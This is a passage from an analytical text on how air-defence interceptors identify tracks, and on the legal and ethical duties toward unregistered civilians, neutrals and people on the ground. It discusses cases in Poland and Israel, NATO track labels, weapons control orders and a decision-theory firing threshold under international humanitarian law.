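Most of the safeguards described so far depend on an entry made in advance, such as a key in a transponder, a filed route or a serial number on a list. A party is registered if the operator's system holds such an entry for it. The law instead protects people and objects because of what they are and how they are used, even if no army knows they exist.

Registration and legal protection overlap only in part. A United Nations relief flight on a filed route normally has both. An air force registers its own fighter jets, but international humanitarian law lets the enemy shoot them down, so their own side spares them by choice. An enemy Shahed drone has neither. The people at risk are unregistered civilians. The law forbids attacks on them, but the interceptor's software has no record of them.

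An object can also lose its legal protection while its entry stays in the database. If the pilot of a registered civil drone starts sending live video to an artillery unit, the other side may lawfully attack the drone, but the database won't show the change. Software that can check for an entry still can't check a legal status that depends on what people are doing with the object.

### Six hard cases

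Suppose an aid agency flies medicine to a cut-off village with a six-rotor delivery drone that has no transponder. The drone is a civilian object, and Additional Protocol I also requires the parties to protect relief consignments. But to an air-defence crew, it looks much like the heavy multirotor drones that Ukraine uses as night bombers. The agency can give both armies its route and timing. The legal protection does not depend on this notice, which helps only if it reaches the right crew before take-off.

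A journalist's quadcopter is harder to spare, because it may be the same model that soldiers fly. Article 79 of the Protocol treats journalists on dangerous assignments as civilians, but a camera cannot see the press card of an operator a kilometre from the drone. Near the front, where almost every quadcopter belongs to an army, a crew can reasonably assume that one is military. That assumption is much harder to defend over a city fifty kilometres back. An army may close the airspace to journalists, but ignoring the closure does not make a journalist's drone a military objective. A mistake usually destroys only a machine and some footage, which probably makes commanders more willing to accept a broad target profile.

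The law is less settled on a neutral state's military drone that strays into a war zone. A navigation fault does not make the drone part of the enemy's forces, but it has entered another state's airspace without permission, and that state may act against the intrusion. A fighter pilot can signal to a stray crewed aircraft and escort it out, but a drone that has lost its link can't respond to signals. The remaining option is to telephone its owner, which takes longer than most engagements. The neutral state can register its drones with both sides in advance, but it must then tell them where it flies.

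An allied aircrew depends almost completely on registration, because the rules on distinction do not protect soldiers from their own side's mistakes. If the ally's aircraft is on a different data network and the two networks do not exchange tracks, the battery cannot identify the crew any more than it can identify the journalist, and the crew has less legal protection.

Crewed light aircraft are weakly registered but have people on board. Many fly without a filed flight plan, and some have no transponder. They are also about as fast as a Shahed. Ukraine has converted the A-22, a two-seat light aircraft, into a long-range attack drone, so a Russian battery could not determine from the aircraft's type alone whether anyone was in the cockpit. In peacetime, Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft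 in flight. In war, such an aircraft is a civilian object unless someone is using it for military action. The risk of killing a pilot is a strong reason to require a person to look at the aircraft before firing.

The clearest legal rule of the six covers aircrew who bail out. Article 42 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress during the descent. If they land in enemy-controlled territory, they must get a chance to surrender before being attacked, unless they are plainly committing a hostile act. Airborne troops are not protected. Nobody registers a parachuting pilot, who may belong to the enemy and was a lawful target a minute earlier.

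An engineer could approximate this rule by programming the interceptor not to engage anything that moves like a person under a parachute, who sinks at roughly five or six metres per second and drifts with the wind. Few weapons in flight move this way. The software would also spare paratroopers and parachuted supplies, because radar doesn't show why somebody jumped, but the law doesn't require attacking them. The remaining danger is that, after any check at launch, the seeker switches from the damaged aircraft to the warm object that has just separated from it.

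A narrow target profile would protect most of these parties better than a longer list of friends. A profile limited to the Shahed's outline should spare the delivery drone, the quadcopter and the parachutist. It should also spare the neutral and allied drones if their shapes are different enough from the Shahed's. If the interceptor instead engages everything unregistered, it could attack all six parties.

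### Where the wreckage falls

Neither registration nor a profile protects people on the ground below an interception. Without air resistance, the wreck of a Shahed hit at a height of 1,000 metres while flying at 50 metres per second would fall for about fourteen seconds and land roughly 700 metres further on. If the crew fires ten seconds later, the wreck lands another 500 metres along the route. At the edge of a town, that delay can determine which street the engine, and perhaps an unexploded warhead, lands on.

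Engineers can't protect people from falling wreckage with a constraint as simple as a blocked sector. A rule against dropping wreckage on inhabited places would stop a battery in a city from firing. Somebody has to compare the harm from shooting with the harm from holding fire. If a drone heading for an apartment block would kill ten people on average, and shooting it down over a hamlet would kill one person in one case out of ten, interception cuts the expected deaths from 10 to 0.1. But it also endangers the people of the hamlet, who were not at risk from that drone.

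Under Additional Protocol I, using violence against an enemy is an attack even if the purpose is purely defensive. An interception in war therefore counts as an attack, and the rules of proportionality and precautions cover the people on the ground. A commander may have to fire earlier, over farmland, to reduce the danger to them if that is feasible.

Polish and allied forces faced a version of this problem on the night of 9–10 September 2025, when Russian drones entered Poland and a retired couple's house in the village of Wyryki-Wola lost its roof. The owner thought a drone had hit it. A week later, press reports relayed by Meduza (2025) cited an anonymous source who said an AMRAAM missile from a Polish F-16 had lost its guidance and struck the house without exploding. According to Polskie Radio, Tomasz Siemoniak, the minister coordinating the security services, said on television that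 everything pointed to a missile fired by "our aircraft". He also said the military would cover the losses.

Prosecutors in Lublin corrected most of those details a year later. The missile was an AIM-9X Sidewinder from a Dutch F-35, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026). The pilots had fired three missiles in the area that night. The Polish military did not know at first whether the stray one came from a Polish or a Dutch aircraft, because both types of jet carry the same missiles. The warhead did explode when it hit the house. It also damaged neighbouring buildings and two cars but injured nobody, according to hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026).

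The cause is still not public. The prosecutors' spokesman said the classified part of the decision might contain the answer to whether the missile missed or malfunctioned. The news site Onet had reported, from its own sources, that a technical fault sent the missile downwards soon after launch. That may be right, but the early anonymous account of an F-16 was wrong about the aircraft, the missile and the explosion.

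The prosecutors found no crime. Poland's operational commander had ordered the shot under procedures meant to protect population centres from approaching drones, and the pilots had acted within their duties. The prosecutors called the damage an unavoidable side effect of a rapid response. General Roman Polko told Rzeczpospolita that the drones might otherwise have flown on to an arms factory or apartment blocks in Lublin. He also said that fighter jets and their missiles are poorly suited to shooting down drones. People made every decision in this engagement, so the case is not evidence about autonomous selection, but it does show that a missile fired under a lawful order to protect larger places can go through a roof in a small one. Seven months later, a fragment of another missile, probably from the same night, was found in an orchard in Jarosławiec, according to TVP Info.

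In an earlier and worse case, an air-defence missile killed two people at a farm company's premises in Przewodów, eastern Poland, on 15 November 2022, according to an official reply published by the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament. Amru reports in *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended* that Polish investigators said the missile, an S-300, came from Ukrainian air defence, and that prosecutors later suspended the case for lack of cooperation from Ukraine. If the investigators are right, a missile fired to protect people in Ukraine killed two people in a country that was not at war.

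The altitude of an interception also affects who is protected. In the 2026 war with Iran, an official quoted in All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* (2026) said that Israel needed to intercept Iranian missiles outside the atmosphere, and that lower interceptions had left shrapnel impact sites all over the country, with the damage hardly counted. Using cheaper, lower-altitude interceptors to save scarce high-altitude ones therefore puts the people below at greater risk. New Lines Magazine's *Unrecognized and Unprotected* reports that on 24 March 2026, a large fragment of an intercepted Iranian missile went through the roof of a makeshift house in the Bedouin village of al-Sara and broke a doctor's leg in two places. The village of about 600 people had two mobile shelters.

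### Iron Dome and the unrecognised villages

Al-Sara is also part of an older dispute over which places Israel's interceptors defend. Iron Dome, which Israel first used in combat in 2011, shoots down short-range rockets, whose paths are easy to predict once their motors burn out. The system's radar tracks the rocket, a computer calculates where it will land, and the system fires only if that point is in an area marked on a map for defence. Marking an area on this map therefore has the opposite effect from blocking a sector, because the system defends the marked areas.

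Ignoring rockets that are not headed for population centres saves many interceptors. Militants fired more than 2,000 rockets at Israel in 2012, and Iron Dome stopped about a quarter of them, according to Oren's *The Almost Impenetrable Dome*. It stopped close to 80% of those liable to hit population centres. Those figures imply that it engaged some 600 rockets and left about 1,400 to fall in fields, in the sea or short of the border. Few would object to this unless there were people in the fields.

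About 100,000 Bedouin citizens of Israel live in 35 villages in the Negev desert that the state does not recognise. The state formally classed these villages as "open space", and in the past Iron Dome did not fully cover them, according to *Lack of protection against missiles and rockets in the unrecognized villages* (2023) by the Negev Coexistence Forum, which campaigns for equal rights for Arabs and Jews in the Negev. Because the villages have no approved plans, residents can't get building permits, and the authorities may demolish what they build, including shelters. In October 2026, Israel demolished around 80 structures in one Negev Bedouin village, affecting some 400 people, according to Arab News' *‘Holding our ground’* (2026).

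Civil rights groups and residents of Bedouin villages petitioned Israel's Supreme Court on 16 July 2014, during a war with Hamas. They mainly asked for portable shelters, but the case also raised Iron Dome. The government told the court that protecting the villages was a low priority, that relatively few rockets fell there, and that residents should lie on the ground. It declined to say whether Iron Dome covered the villages. This account comes from *State* (2014), by the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, whose lawyers represented the petitioners. While the case was pending, a rocket killed a Bedouin man, Auda al-Wadj, and wounded four of his relatives.

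On 20 July the judges declined to intervene. According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court rejects petition demanding bomb shelters in southern Beduin villages*, they accepted that limited resources and a lower threat explained the lack of immediate protection, and that the state was not discriminating. ACRI's *High Court of Justice Refuses to Intervene in Lack of Protection* (2014) reports that the judges said they had no data on how Iron Dome operated, because the defence ministry had supplied none, but believed that practical considerations governed its use and that a village's absence from a map made no difference.

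A later statement by the state is hard to reconcile with that belief. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court to state* (2015) reported that in July 2015 the Justice Ministry listed "integrating the villages" into Iron Dome's protected space among the improvements it had made, so at least some of the villages had probably been outside that space before. The state also agreed in principle to place shelters in some villages, and the court urged it to put more near schools and other public buildings.

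In January 2017, the Home Front Command, the military body responsible for civil protection, said that a few shelters at schools and clinics might cause a dangerous rush to get in. It considered it dozens of times more important that people follow its instructions for open areas, such as lying down or using a trench. The court did not order the state to supply shelters.

During another war in May 2021, several organisations asked the defence minister, Benny Gantz, to have the villages defined as populated areas in Iron Dome. Answering a question that a member of parliament submitted that June, Gantz said the system covered every "continuous cluster of buildings", including those in unrecognised villages. This rule is better than one based on legal recognition because it depends on whether buildings are there, but somebody must still decide how close together scattered shacks must be to form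 a cluster.

Rockets killed seven Bedouin residents, six of them children, in the first weeks of the war that began on 7 October 2023. The New Arab's *From Iron Dome to bomb shelters* blames Iron Dome's programming, which it says treats the villages as zones where no interception takes place. As evidence, it cites a rocket that the army said had landed in an open area on the war's first day, although photographs showed it had hit a Palestinian vehicle in the Negev. The army's report was wrong, but that does not show what Iron Dome's map contained. By then, official spokesmen said the whole region was inside the protected area.

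Nobody outside the military can check whether interception systems class the unrecognised villages as open areas unless the military publishes where rockets were heading and which ones it engaged. In March 2026, the Negev Coexistence Forum's *Civil Defense Infrastructure Disparities in Bedouin Communities in the Negev* repeated that the systems often do so, but offered no new evidence. The Israeli military has given no clear answer when asked specifically about these villages, according to New Lines. Nati Yefet, spokesman for the villages' regional council, told the magazine that residents see serious attempts at interception only near the Nevatim airbase and the city of Be'er Sheva. The fragments that landed on al-Sara show that Israel intercepts missiles near the villages, but not that it does so to protect them.

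Shelter shortages are better documented. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Compilation of Reports on Government Bodies' Handling of Emergency Situations* (2026) found that about 3.2 million residents, a third of the country, lacked standard protection in January 2025, and that the shortage was particularly acute among the Negev Bedouin. By that month, the state had installed 135 portable shelters and 64 barriers of earth-filled containers across the Bedouin areas where people live in unregistered structures. In spring 2026, Yefet's council counted about 400 shelters of all kinds in the unrecognised villages, which needed around 15,000. The Home Front Command planned another 100, but only for recognised villages. ACRI's *Schools in Unrecognized Villages* (2026) reports that in August an audit it commissioned found no effective protected space at any of 11 schools in unrecognised villages.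 About 7,200 children attend these schools.

Gaps in interception are more dangerous for people who lack shelters. The only Israeli civilian critically injured in Iran's attack of April 2024 was Amina al-Hassouni, a seven-year-old Bedouin girl. A missile fragment came through the roof of her home in an unrecognised village near an airbase. *When rockets fall, Bedouin Israeli citizens have nowhere to hide* (Michigan Public, 2024) reports her father as saying that the authorities destroy anything the residents build to protect themselves.

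### Is it wrong to spare only one's own side?

The objection to sparing only one's own side can be set out as five steps:

1. All civilians have an equal claim not to be killed, whatever their nationality.
2. Operators register people largely because of their allegiance, their legal recognition by a state or their access to the right equipment.
3. None of these things affects whether it is permissible to kill a civilian.
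4. An interceptor that spares only registered parties will therefore kill or endanger some civilians for reasons that can't justify it.
5. If the operators could feasibly have prevented this, they have wronged those civilians.

Hardly anyone rejects the first step when it concerns killing. The second is a factual claim that describes IFF keys and shared tracks well. The fourth holds for a weapon that fires at everything unregistered, but much less for one with a narrow target profile or an operator who has time to refuse. The last step depends on what counts as "feasibly". A crew with six seconds can't telephone an aid agency, but its commanders had months to set up a notification line.

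The argument does not cover enemy soldiers. International humanitarian law (IHL) allows an army to attack them because of their part in the fighting, so the army may spare its own pilots and shoot down the enemy's. IHL also lets a commander choose which power station or city to defend, and deciding not to intercept a missile is not an attack on the people it hits.

IHL does not let a commander give civilians less weight because of their nationality. Additional Protocol I defines civilians as people who do not belong to armed forces, so foreign and enemy civilians count fully when a commander weighs the expected harm from an interception. Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but both accept distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law. A Ukrainian battery commander who expects missiles to come down in Poland has to give Polish farm workers the same weight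 as Ukrainian ones.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party can't excuse a failure to take precautions by citing time pressure created by its own choice of method. The briefing doesn't cover autonomous weapons, but the duties it relies on apply to every attack. The objection is weaker for interceptors than for the offensive targeting the briefing discusses, because the incoming missile largely determines how much time is available. It still applies to a commander who could have placed sensors further forward but chose not to.

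The objection to unequal defence also assumes that leaving people undefended can wrong them even though somebody else fires the rocket. Military planners have two replies, and the first is that interceptors are scarce. A battery that has 60 interceptors and fires two at each rocket can engage 30 rockets. If 25 rockets in a salvo of 100 are heading for towns, it can engage all 25 by ignoring the rest. If it engages rockets in order of arrival until it runs out, on average 17 or 18 of the 25 get past unengaged. The Supreme Court made a similar point about portable shelters, saying that covering one area would expose another.

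This is a good reason to ignore rockets that will hit empty ground, but a weaker one for ignoring those aimed at a village without shelters. Suppose one rocket threatens twenty people in a town and another threatens twenty in such a village. If nine in ten townspeople reach a safe room, two remain exposed, compared with all twenty villagers. A rule meant to save the most lives would therefore give priority to intercepting the village's rocket, unless so few people lived near its point of impact that more were exposed in the town. After the 2014 hearing, ACRI's lawyer Auni Banna said that a rocket is far more dangerous where houses are mostly aluminium and there are no shelters or sirens.

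Outsiders also find it hard to tell when a shortage of interceptors is the real reason for a decision. During the 2026 war, a ballistic missile killed nine people in Beit Shemesh. According to an Israeli press report collected by Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, officials later said that the air force had not fired an Arrow, its high-altitude interceptor, and that an Arrow would have had a significantly better chance of stopping the missile than the interceptor it used. A military official denied that any policy limited the use of interceptors. All Israel News reports that the choice between systems is largely automated under a policy that the air force sets. Any preference for one place over another would therefore be in that policy before the missile is launched, and neither the residents nor a court would be likely to see it.

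The second reply is that a state owes more to its own population than to strangers. The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin defended a strong version of this view in 2005, ranking the safety of a state's own soldiers above that of uninvolved foreigners outside its control. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer answered in 2009 that an army should take the same care around the other side's civilians as it would around its own. They were arguing about the risks of ground combat, but the distinction also applies to air defence. A special duty to its own people can justify Ukraine in defending Kharkiv before a foreign city, but it does not follow that Ukraine may drop wreckage on foreigners more readily than on Ukrainians.

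The Bedouin of the Negev are Israeli citizens, so a state's duty to its own population is a reason to protect them. According to the Negev Coexistence Forum's 2026 paper, the Supreme Court held in an earlier case, *Wasser*, that the state need not protect citizens from every threat and may consider its budget, but owes a reasonable response to those concretely exposed to rocket fire. That standard allows the state to defend a dense city first, but gives much less support to the Home Front Command's position on warning sirens. The Command told the State Comptroller that it was difficult to invest public resources in a settlement "that is not legally regulated".

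## What the system does with an unidentified object

An aid agency's medicine drone, a journalist's quadcopter and a stray light aircraft would all appear on a battery's display as unidentified tracks. Whether the battery fires on them depends on the label they get, the standing order in force at the time and how much certainty is required to fire.

### Seven labels for a track

NATO forces sort tracks into standard identities so that a label means the same on a Polish screen as on a Dutch one. NATO's *Military Symbols for Land Based Systems* (1998) defines the seven main identities. "Pending" means that someone still has to determine the track's identity, while "unknown" means that someone has evaluated the track and failed to identify it. A pending label should last seconds, but an unknown one can last for the whole flight. If a display shows both as a blank, the crew cannot tell whether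 anyone has evaluated the track.

An "assumed friend" is a track that a crew takes to be friendly because of its characteristics, behaviour or origin. A "suspect" is potentially hostile on the same sort of evidence, or because of its nationality. "Friend" and "hostile" require stronger evidence, since a "friend" belongs to a declared friendly nation and a "hostile" is a positively identified enemy. A track is "neutral" only if something about it indicates that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces, so a glider that has no radio and does nothing suspicious stays "unknown".

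The standard also has the code word "zombie" for a suspect aircraft that obeys air traffic control or follows a recognised traffic pattern. The label is useful because an attacker might hide among airliners, but an airliner with one odd feature, such as a wrong transponder code, could also receive it.

None of these labels is permission to fire. In the radio vocabulary that American pilots use, a "bogey" is an unknown aircraft and a "bandit" is an identified enemy, but even "bandit" implies no authority to engage, according to Wikipedia's *Multiservice tactical brevity code*. Displays can make enemy and unknown objects harder to tell apart. *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a US Department of Defense standard for display symbols, specifies the same solid line for hostile and unknown tracks once a weapon can engage them, so the operator has to rely on the rest of the symbol.

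A correct label can also go out of date when two tracks become hard to tell apart. Farrell (2024), writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes the danger of confusing an enemy track with a civilian aircraft's. Suppose one track is 95% likely to be hostile and the other 5%, and the two objects then fly so close together that the software can no longer tell which is which. Each track is now 50% likely to be hostile. A simple label on the screen doesn't account for this ambiguity, but Farrell's method does by recalculating how likely each track is to be hostile.

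### One unknown under three orders

The weapons control status is the standing order that sets how certain identification must be. *JP 3-01*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for defence against aircraft and missiles, defines three. Under "weapons free", units may fire on any target they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only on targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on orders from above. The rules of engagement, the standing instructions on the use of force, apply under all three.

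Under a "weapons tight" order, the interceptor may fire only at objects identified as hostile. If a commander changes the order to "weapons free", it may fire at anything not identified as friendly, so an unidentified glider becomes a target even though its behavior hasn't changed.

| Label | Weapons free | Weapons tight |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | No shot | No shot |
| Assumed friend | The wording permits a shot, since the identification is not positive | No shot |
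| Neutral | The wording permits a shot, so the rules of engagement have to forbid it | No shot |
| Pending or unknown | The wording permits a shot | No shot |
| Suspect | The wording permits a shot | No shot until someone identifies it as hostile |
| Hostile | Shot permitted | Shot permitted |

Human officers know that they must not shoot at an airliner the crew has correctly labelled "neutral". But the airliner is still not "positively identified as friendly", so a battery's software could shoot at it if the programmer encoded only the one-sentence definition of weapons free.

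Commanders can set different statuses for different weapons, areas and threats. They may declare weapons free around an important government site and weapons tight everywhere else. They can also treat ballistic missiles differently from aircraft, which makes sense because no airliner flies like a ballistic missile. The doctrine also normally lets any unit under direct threat from a missile engage it, whether "friend or foe", and the missile has nobody on board.

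American forces generally pass the status by voice and text chat, not over the data link, so a person probably has to receive the order and change an automated battery's setting. A crew that misses the change from free back to tight will keep treating unknowns as targets.

If an officer recognises an airliner after launch and orders "cease engagement", the crew stops firing, but missiles already in flight may continue to the target. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, which also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight if technically possible.

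The US Army manual *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023; updated 2025) applies the same three statuses to drones. A unit can identify a drone positively, by its appearance, signals or IFF reply, or procedurally, by where, when, how high and in what direction it flies. Positive identification is preferred, but most units are expected to combine the two. Many friendly drones have no IFF, so a unit under weapons free may shoot down its own. Under weapons tight, an enemy quadcopter may escape because nobody can show whose it is.

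### What a crew can do besides firing

The simplest response is to wait, since each second of watching an object's behaviour gives more evidence of what it is. Suppose a crew detects an object ten kilometres away and must fire before it comes within three. If the object is a propeller-driven Shahed flying at 50 metres per second, the crew has 140 seconds. RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron* lists the jet-powered Geran-4's speed as up to 500 kilometres an hour, which would leave the crew about 50 seconds.

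The crew can use this time to send an IFF query, check flight plans or telephone a neighbouring unit. It can also broadcast a warning by radio, but this helps only if a pilot is listening on that frequency and realises the warning is meant for them. A drone has no one on board to answer, and a hobby pilot on the ground has no aviation radio.

Inspection means sending a camera or an aircraft to look at the object. Justin Bronk, who wrote the RUSI commentary, says this is hard at night because the drones are small and matt black, and the crew has to find them in near total darkness, often without reliable satellite navigation. He recommends two-seat aircraft so that one person can search with a thermal camera while the other flies. Inspection does not always identify the object. In September 2026 Italian fighters shot down a drone over Lithuania that Bronk still describes as unknown.

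Jamming may make a commercial quadcopter land or fly home, which would spare one that belongs to a journalist. Jamming has little effect on a drone that follows a stored route. Jamming satellite navigation can also disrupt airliners far from the intended target.

If the system refers the decision to a person, its designers also have to choose what it does when nobody answers. If it holds fire when the link fails, it may let an attacker through, but if it fires, it may kill someone an officer would have spared.

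*Small Drones, Big Problems* is a June 2026 handbook by Joint Interagency Task Force 401, a Pentagon group that coordinates defence against drones. According to an article of the same title in the trade journal Inside Unmanned Systems (2026), the handbook puts shooting last, after detecting a drone, denying it anything worth seeing and disrupting its flight. It recommends that units rehearse what they will do when identification is incomplete. One of its examples is Langley air base in Virginia, where unidentified drones came and went for 17 days in December 2023. The air force moved its F-22 fighters before officials could identify the drones or their operators. The handbook limits AI to sorting sensor data and flagging anomalies, and leaves people to decide what to engage.

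The Pentagon's policy for bases inside the United States, signed in December 2025, gives commanders more freedom. According to the US Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, the department "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria". Commanders judge the "totality of circumstances", and unauthorised surveillance can count as a threat. Each base had 60 days to write its own procedures, so two bases may well treat the same unknown drone differently. Engineers cannot program a judgement of the "totality of circumstances", so an automated interceptor on such a base would need either a human decision or a much narrower local rule.

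### When a shot is worth the risk

Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing between firing and holding fire. Let *p* be the probability that the object is hostile, *Cw* the cost of a wrong shot and *Cm* the cost of letting an attacker through, both in the same unit, such as expected deaths. If the crew fires, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *Cw*. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × *Cm*. Firing has the lower expected cost when

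*p* > *Cw* / (*Cw* + *Cm*)

If firing wrongly and failing to fire on an attacker would do equal harm, the crew should fire when the object is more than 50% likely to be an attacker. If the object is either an airliner with 150 people on board or a drone that would kill five, that threshold rises to 150/155, or about 97%. If it is either an attacker that would kill one person or somebody's unmanned quadcopter, and planners value the quadcopter at a hundredth of a life, the threshold falls to about 1%, so the crew should fire even when the object is almost 99% likely to be harmless.

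That last result depends heavily on *Cw*, which has to be an average over everything the object might be if it isn't hostile. Suppose one harmless object in a hundred is a two-seat aircraft. Shooting at a harmless object then kills a further 0.02 people on average, and the threshold roughly triples to 3%. Someone who considers only quadcopters will estimate *Cw* too low.

The simple rule also treats a shot at a real attacker as free, although wreckage falls and missiles go astray. Let *D* be the expected cost of firing at all, and *h* the chance that the shot hits, assumed to be the same for hostile and harmless objects. The condition becomes

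*p* > (*Cw* + *D*/*h*) / (*Cw* + *Cm*)

If *Cw* and *Cm* are both five deaths, *D* is half a death and half of shots hit, the threshold is 60% instead of 50%. If *D*/*h* is larger than *Cm*, the threshold exceeds 100%, and the crew should let the object pass even if it is certain to be an attacker.

Both formulas compare only firing with never firing. Suppose the object is 50% likely to be hostile and either mistake would kill ten people, so firing and holding fire each lead to five expected deaths. A radio call would settle the object's identity in twenty seconds, but the delay would give an attacker an extra 5% chance of getting through. Calling first would therefore lead to 0.5 × 0.05 × 10, or 0.25, expected deaths. The threshold therefore applies only at the last moment when the crew can still fire, after it has made any worthwhile calls.

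A hard constraint, such as a ban on shots into an air corridor, holds whatever the value of *p*, so an overconfident classifier cannot override it. Making *Cw* very large does not give the same protection. Even if *Cw* is a thousand times *Cm*, the threshold is only 99.9%, and learned classifiers sometimes give higher scores than that to objects they have misidentified. A designer who chooses the hard constraint accepts in advance that a real attacker in the corridor will get through.

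### One classifier in two skies

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, and a classifier's accuracy alone does not determine *p*. For example, a hypothetical classifier flags 99% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1% of all others. It runs first in a quiet sky over a city, then during a raid at the front.

| | Quiet sky | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks | 10,000 | 120 |
| Hostile tracks | 20 | 100 |
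| Hostile tracks flagged | 19.8 | 99 |
| Other tracks flagged | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 17% | about 99.8% |

An alarm multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by 99, because the classifier is 99 times as likely to flag a hostile object as a harmless one. In the raid, the odds start at 5 to 1 and rise to 495 to 1. In the quiet sky, they start at 1 to 499, so even after an alarm the object is about five times as likely to be harmless as hostile.

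Suppose the developers tune the system at the front. They find that almost every alarm is correct, so they let the system fire on an alarm alone. If the army then moves the system to the city without changing this setting, it will fire on about 100 harmless objects for every 20 hostile ones. The classifier is no worse than before, and an acceptance test that measured only the 99% and the 1% would give the same result in both places.

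Moving a cautious setting from the city to the front causes the opposite problem. A second check before every shot is sensible over the city, but during a raid it delays the crew and barely improves accuracy. An unflagged object is also far more likely to be hostile in the raid, at about one in 20 compared with about one in 50,000 over the city, so a crew that ignores everything the classifier has not flagged takes a real risk.

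Confidence scores have the same weakness. A score of 99% may be accurate for training data in which half the objects are hostile, but the correct figure for the same object over the city is about 17%. Engineers can correct the score if they know the real share of hostile objects, but that share can change within minutes when a raid begins. It also rises when the authorities close the airspace, because closure removes most of the harmless traffic, and this makes each alarm more likely to be correct.

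A second sensor helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two alarms from equally good, independent sensors raise the probability over the city to about 95%, which is still below the 97% threshold for a possible airliner. If the same head-on silhouette confuses both cameras, the second alarm adds very little.

### Doubt in the law

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Queguiner's survey of the precautions an attacker must take relies mainly on this article and stresses that they are limited to what is feasible. When Algeria joined the treaty, it declared that feasibility depends on the circumstances, information and means available at the time, according to the text in WIPO's legal database. On that reading, better-equipped forces must do more to verify a target. If there is time, a battery with a thermal camera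 and a line to air traffic control has to use both, while a soldier with a rifle has only binoculars to use.

If doubt remains about a person's status, that person counts as a civilian under Article 50. Article 52 requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is not contributing to military action.

These rules fit an unknown track imperfectly. The presumption in Article 52 covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, as an airliner clearly does. A crew that doesn't know what kind of object it is looking at can't tell whether that presumption applies, although Article 50 still covers anyone who may be on board. In air warfare, Article 49 also applies this part of the treaty only where civilians on land may be affected, and otherwise leaves the existing law as it was. Lawyers therefore also rely on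 customary law and on non-binding manuals by groups of experts.

The *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), from a Harvard research programme, requires all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft in flight is a military objective, using the best means available given how immediate the threat is. The evidence it lists includes visual identification, answers to radio warnings, heat and radar signatures, transponder codes, height, speed and course, and information from air traffic control. When in doubt, a crew must presume that an airliner is not contributing to military action. An airliner does not lose its protection merely by entering a no-fly zone. The San Remo Manual of 1994, which covers war at sea, also exempts civil airliners from attack unless they meet narrow conditions.

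The United States long rejected the presumption. Its 2015 *Law of War Manual* quoted the rules on doubt in Articles 50 and 52 but said that customary law contained no such presumption, as Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts. The Department of Defense replaced this passage in July 2023. Under the new text, which Lawfare compares with the old, commanders must presume that persons and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. The department called this a legal duty when it announced the change, and added a section on the duty to verify targets.

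The effect of this change is debatable. The new text describes the presumption as the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgement, and a footnote qualifies it further. Another post in the Articles of War series, subtitled "The Civilian Presumption Misnomer", argues that "presumption" is the wrong word. If almost any information can displace the presumption, it will rarely decide a case in which the crew has some evidence. It matters much more when the crew has no evidence about a track, because a lack of evidence can no longer justify firing.

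Weapons free, an order to engage anything not identified as friendly, seems to reverse the presumption. The two are compatible only if the circumstances indicate that an unidentified object is hostile, for example because the authorities have closed the airspace, warned pilots and confirmed that a raid is under way. Otherwise, the rules of engagement have to be stricter than the wording of the order.

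### Can a number satisfy the duty to verify?

Article 57 requires a crew to do everything feasible to verify a target, which is different from reaching a set level of confidence. Suppose the firing threshold is 97% and a classifier gives a score of 98%. A crew that has two minutes to spare but fires without checking the list of airliners on its other screen has met the threshold but has not done everything feasible. Another crew might have only six seconds, check everything it can and reach only 80%. That crew would have met Article 57's verification requirement despite missing the threshold.

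Under the formula, a high *Cm* also lowers the threshold, but the presumption limits how far it can fall. Following the formula in the quadcopter example would mean firing on an object that was 99% likely to be harmless, and the available information can hardly "indicate" that such an object is a military objective. The law therefore sets a minimum threshold. Planners may require more certainty when a mistake would be terrible, but they can't go below the minimum, however valuable the defended area is. No treaty gives this minimum as a percentage. A minimum below 50% would be hard to defend, at least for objects that might be civilian, and many lawyers would want a considerably higher one.

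Whether a machine may apply even a lawful threshold depends on a wider dispute over what international humanitarian law (IHL) requires. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) distinguish two readings. On the first, the law regulates only effects, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. On the second, it also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. They find that IHL does not settle the question in general.

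On the first reading, a numerical threshold could be enough if the system verified targets as well as a competent crew would and its designers had shown this for the place where it would operate. On the second, a person would have to decide that the threshold, the target profile and the base rate suit the particular place and time of use. Boulanin and colleagues also set out conditions that apply on either reading. Users must be able to foresee the weapon's effects reliably, limit them as the law requires and trace them back to responsible people. A threshold tuned at the front and used over a city fails the first condition, because its users no longer know how often it will be wrong.

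A number is therefore most defensible as one necessary condition for firing, alongside the hard constraints and proof that the required checks were done. Civil airliners are a severe test of such a scheme. They are large, follow published routes and broadcast their identity, yet crews have still shot them down.

### Iran Air 655

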